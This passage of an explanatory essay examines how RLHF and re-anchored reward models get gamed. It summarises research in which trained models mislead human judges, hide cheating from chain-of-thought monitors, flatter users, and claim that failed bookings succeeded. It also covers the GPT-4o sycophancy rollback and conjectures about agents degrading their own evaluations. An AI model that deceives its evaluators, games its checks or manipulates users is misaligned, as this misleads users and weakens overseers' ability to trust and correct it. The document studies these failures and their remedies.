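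Developers can avoid part of the problem by sampling real episodes and judging them afterwards, because the optimiser then can't tell, while acting, which episodes will be checked. This works well for written answers, where a late correction does little harm, but not for actions with irreversible consequences, which are the ones developers most need to test in an artificial setting.

### Why a check loses value in training

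*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes several uses of an evaluation, including giving feedback during training and building confidence that a system is safe. An evaluation used for both purposes gives less confidence that the system is safe.

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models would game their evaluator. A check catches 18 of them and passes all 80 honest models, so only 2 of the 82 models that pass (2.4%) would game the evaluator. The developer then trains the 18 failures until they pass too. If this training cures half of them and teaches the other half to behave well only under that check, all 100 models pass, but 11 of them would still game the evaluator. A pass is now much weaker evidence of honesty than it was before the training.

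Repeating the check can't separate the cured models from the others. A different check that also catches nine in ten, and that hasn't been used in training, would let through only about one of the 11. If the developer then trained on the new check's results too, that check would lose its value in the same way.

For reasoning models, one such held-back check is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A monitor can read it for signs that the model intends to cheat. But if training rewards the model for what its reasoning contains, the model may learn to cheat without revealing it there. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from the graders that set rewards.

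Optimisers don't always succeed in adapting to a new anchor. Some of OpenAI's automated graders accidentally saw models' reasoning during training. OpenAI found no evidence that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. That is reassuring about this accident, but successful concealment would also leave no visible damage.

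OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, during training and before release. Like held-out judgements, these measurements stop being independent if a developer keeps adjusting training until the results look good, even if no grader sees the model's reasoning.

### Secrecy, variety and chance

People who design metrics for schools and companies have faced similar problems for much longer. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several ways to make gaming harder, all of which have drawbacks.

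One defence is to keep the metric secret. Manheim points out that a metric becomes less secret as people receive rewards and work out what earned them, so it works best if the evaluator uses it once and then changes it. Schools do this by writing new exams every year, but pupils who know the usual types of question still have an advantage. Hardt and colleagues similarly object that outsiders can often learn a hidden rule from its decisions. A reward model can hardly stay secret during training, when the policy receives thousands or millions of scores from it. Secrecy is more realistic for checks that give the policy no reward.

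Another option is to use several different metrics. Even a rough measure of science and art gives a school less reason to neglect them. But Manheim warns that more exams don't help if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way. For language models, the metrics have to draw on different sources of evidence, such as running code, expert review and later outcomes, rather than on several reward models trained on the same labels.

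Evaluators can also choose part of the metric at random or after the event, for example by drawing the weights at random once everyone has acted. This makes it less rewarding to exploit any particular measure. Manheim mainly worries that people find such methods unfair and lose motivation. That matters less for a model in training, although random weights also make the reward a less accurate guide to what people want.

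Manheim's example of the phonics check, a British reading test, shows how a check can lose its value outside AI. Researchers developed it to identify first-year pupils at risk of reading difficulties, and found it useful for that. The authorities then used it to hold teachers and schools to account. Manheim says it became almost useless as an addition to existing assessments, though very valuable for grading schools. He gives no figures for how far scores rose without any improvement in reading, so the example illustrates the mechanism without showing how large the effect was.

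### When refitting contains the failure

Re-anchoring can plausibly contain adversarial failure if the anchor is true, unpredictable and out of the agent's reach. If any of these conditions isn't met, re-anchoring probably delays the failure at best. The direct evidence is limited because the only adversary in these experiments that planned around refits was a simple search program.

The anchor has to be accurate because an adaptive agent benefits most from mistakes that its judges keep making. Each refit removes exploits that depend on tracking error, but those that depend on anchor error continue to be rewarded in every round. Frequent refits could even push such an agent towards the judges' persistent mistakes by removing its other exploits.

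If the agent can predict the checks, fresh labels cover only its behaviour under observation. The refitted reward model may then fit those labels perfectly, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the hacking gap has closed.

The anchor is out of reach if the agent can't influence how people or machines produce the labels. Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge that an agent could attack the system that runs and measures its programs. None of the deceptions they found involved such an attack, but they don't expect this to remain true of more capable systems. When people produce the labels, the agent might influence those people.

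Even an anchor that meets all three conditions deters gaming only when the gain is small compared with the penalty. If an unchecked episode gained the agent 1,000 instead of 1, and the penalty stayed at 9, the developer would have to check more than 99% of episodes. Random checks are therefore a poor defence against rare actions with very large payoffs, which developers have to prevent in advance. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses in which they have tools.

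## When optimisation acts on the people who judge

Re-anchoring relies on people judging new outputs about as well as they judged the old ones. Training can undermine this because it rewards whatever wins approval, including answers that are harder to check. A policy can exploit a fixed weakness in its labellers, such as a taste for long answers. It can also make them worse at judging, which increases the anchor error itself.

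The identity G − M = (G − H) + (H − M) splits the total gap into anchor error, G − H, and the reward model's error in matching the labels, H − M. Once the model matches the labels perfectly, H − M is zero, so all of the remaining loss is anchor error and another refit cannot reduce it.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right. Labellers approve 80% of the right answers and, at first, 40% of the wrong ones. The developer refits the reward model perfectly each round, and training makes wrong answers convincing more easily than it makes them right. The anchor error in the table is the share of right answers minus the share that labellers approve.

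| Stage | Right answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval | Average anchor error | Approval gained by putting a wrong answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 60% | −10 points | 40 points |
| After one round | 50% | 55% | 67.5% | −17.5 points | 25 points |
| After two rounds | 50% | 65% | 72.5% | −22.5 points | 15 points |

A developer who tracks approval sees steady progress, although the model is right no more often than before. The incentive to be right also shrinks every round. If labellers ended up approving wrong answers as often as right ones, new labels would contain no information about correctness.

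### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real people. It distinguishes three rewards that correspond to G, H and M: whether an output is correct, what a person with limited time thinks of it, and the automatic reward that training maximises.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge outputs for 250 questions per task, from both before and after training. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

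The question-answering model had two separate training runs. One used a general reward model trained on public votes on chatbot answers, and the other used a reward model trained on human verdicts on arguments of this kind. For programs, training rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly checked code with a few simple tests of their own.

| Training run | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
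|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was anchor error. In the second run, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators were no less careful with the trained models' outputs. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so students had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example,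 the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but had an obvious mistake.

A later attempt to reproduce part of this result failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage. Training under these conditions can still teach a policy to sound correct, even though it can't teach it to answer correctly.

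They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had ended near 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. So the missing passages explain most of the difference in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

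Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and tested only one of the three training runs. Training had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. However, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

The forum version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

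Readers in the study did have the passage, and they still approved far more wrong answers from the trained model. The study shows that training can make a model much better at fooling people, but it's weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this to a model that has the information it needs.

### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and think it is greater when developers train on ratings from users instead of paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied that case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where they trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their procedure is a form of re-anchoring, because in each round simulated users rate conversations with the latest model, which then trains on those ratings before the next round.

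The starting model had gone through safety training and rarely behaved badly. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in all four of the settings they tried, and the behaviour grew more extreme as training continued:

- In therapy-like chats, it encouraged violence, drug use or theft when users wanted support for them.
- As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.
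- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with users' views however extreme they were.

Fresh ratings couldn't correct the booking assistant, because the simulated users never saw the error message.

In a further test, only some of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved well with everybody else. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data during training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats but improved scores on those tests.

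The main limitation is that another language model played the users, following instructions that made it reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues admit that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. Their results show what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on exploitable feedback, but not how often real users give such feedback.

At least one case involved real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,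 and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The new ratings came from the same kind of judge as before, so they didn't reveal an error those judges shared. User feedback still had some use, since it was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem two days after release.

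### How well current models persuade

Training can only reinforce persuasion a model is capable of, and current models are very capable. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about British policy issues in text chats. The people included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to research the issues and could earn bonuses. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system by about 21 pence.

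Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If labellers are equally bad at this, they will reward false claims in every round.

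The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed, with about 55 words per message instead of 294. This suggests developers could protect labellers a little by limiting answer length or allowing more reading time. But even under those limits, the AI was as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it.

The study doesn't show how much a model would mislead labellers. Participants were forming their own opinions in chats of about 14 minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them. A labeller usually compares finished answers and may be able to check facts.

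### When it might pay to degrade the evaluation

Besides proving that a fixed evaluation leads an agent to neglect whatever it omits, Wang and Huang ask what happens when the agent can weaken the evaluation itself. The agent could spend some of its effort on making its outputs harder to assess, so that the evaluation covers fewer qualities. Wang and Huang call this the Campbell regime. (Manheim and Garrabrant's version of Campbell's law is different, because there the agent exploits a metric without damaging it.)

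Their first conjecture is that the agent puts all its effort into the work until its capability passes some threshold, after which it gains more by spending some effort on degrading the evaluation. The second is that just beyond this threshold, making the agent more capable may leave people worse off.

Wang and Huang say they have proved neither conjecture. Their theorems cover only agents that take the evaluation as given. The conjectures also assume that an evaluation's coverage never increases as the agent becomes more capable, which Wang and Huang consider plausible but open to dispute, and that an agent can reduce coverage further by spending effort on it. They argue that extra work brings diminishing returns, so at some point degrading the evaluation should become the better use of effort. They haven't shown in general that this would remain true as capability keeps growing.

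A bigger gap in the argument is that an agent in Wang and Huang's model lowers its own score when it reduces the evaluation's coverage, because evaluation can only add to its reward for a quality. In the earlier case, with two equally valuable qualities and evaluation supplying half of the agent's motivation, the agent's best possible score is 1.41 if the evaluation covers both qualities and 1.12 if it covers one. The agent gains from degrading the evaluation only if evaluators give credit for things they can no longer assess, which the conjecture needs as a separate assumption. The students who approved wrong programs they couldn't follow suggest that this assumption is reasonable.

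The following invented example adds that assumption. Effort e on the work produces quality √e, and each unit of effort on persuasion adds 0.1 to approval without improving quality. The agent maximises approval.

| Total effort available | Effort on work | Effort on persuasion | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 36 | 25 | 11 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 12.5 |

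The threshold here is 25. Above that, all extra capability goes into persuasion, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will reward that persuasion.

But the threshold depends on persuasion having constant returns. If effort p on persuasion added 0.5√p to approval instead, the agent would spend a fifth of its effort on persuasion at every level of capability. Quality doesn't fall as capability grows in either version, so the second conjecture needs further assumptions. Nobody has measured how the returns to persuasion and to honest work compare in a real model.

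### Causal or adversarial failure

Training alone could produce everything Wen et al. and Williams et al. observed. In Garrabrant's scheme, this is a causal failure, because training changes what people think of an answer without improving the answer. Even a model that targets only 2% of users doesn't need a plan, because training can reinforce different answers for different kinds of user.

The failure becomes adversarial if an agent influences its judges to serve its own aims. Some of the reasoning Williams and colleagues collected looks adversarial, because models wrote that they would manipulate users, usually for the users' own good. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The researchers think training distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned a high reward, so they don't treat it as proof of intent.

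The remedy depends on whether the influence was planned. If it wasn't, developers can stop rewarding it. For example, once users can see that a booking failed, lying about it no longer earns a good rating and training will discourage it. An agent that plans could go on lying to users who can't check, so developers would also need checks that it can't predict.

A method that catches planned deception may miss influence that nobody planned. Researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to catch a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe scored 99.3% at ranking flawed outputs above sound ones, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues later tested a similar probe on models from their own training runs, and it did little better than guessing.

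### Changing what the judges know

Asking the same judges again with the same information does not fix this failure and may make it worse. The evidence that it gets worse comes mainly from simulated users, because nobody has run repeated rounds with real labellers and a separate record of the truth. Some alternatives give the judges better information, while others change who judges or replace the judges' approval with a measurement.

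One option is to ask for judgements after the consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, note that a person who rates advice straight away is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, which the advice itself can distort. Their method simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, then collects the rating. The outcome simulation doesn't use the chatbot's answer, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

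Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. A purchase that lacked the feature the shopper needed scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price. When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average outcome fell below zero, so shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When training used ratings given after the simulated outcome, both satisfaction and outcomes improved. They found similar patterns for restaurant and course recommendations, and report that people in an online study were also better off and more satisfied with the hindsight-trained chatbot.

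The largest weakness is that somebody has to know the consequences. It is easy to simulate whether a television has a certain resolution, but much harder to simulate the effects of medical or career advice. A wrong simulation would still teach the chatbot to give wrong advice, even though the chatbot couldn't manipulate it. The evaluator also still sees the conversation, which may affect the rating. Waiting for real outcomes avoids the simulation but can take months. The wait might also help, because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

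Judges could also get help from other models. An AI critic can point out errors in an answer. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides. Wen and colleagues recommend more work on these methods, but warn that most studies haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Williams and colleagues tried a simpler kind of help, using a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm and stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political chats, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned bad behaviour from the borderline ones it missed. Critics and debaters can also be persuasive when they are wrong. A debate helps only if the truth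 is easier to defend than a falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuade about as well as true ones, which gives reason to doubt that it is.

Another proposal is to use raters who never interact with the trained model. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its answers to that person as it can with a user. This protection disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did. It also doesn't protect against weaknesses that most people share. Wen and colleagues' question-answering reward models learned from other people's labels, yet the trained model still misled newly recruited readers. And if raters never see the trained model's outputs, they can't correct its new mistakes.

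Finally, developers can reward measured outcomes instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This is probably the strongest remedy where a good measurement exists, but a narrow measurement becomes another proxy. The programming model that misled students was also rewarded for a measured outcome, passing the two easiest tests. More thorough tests would help with code, but they are much harder to devise for political answers or personal advice.
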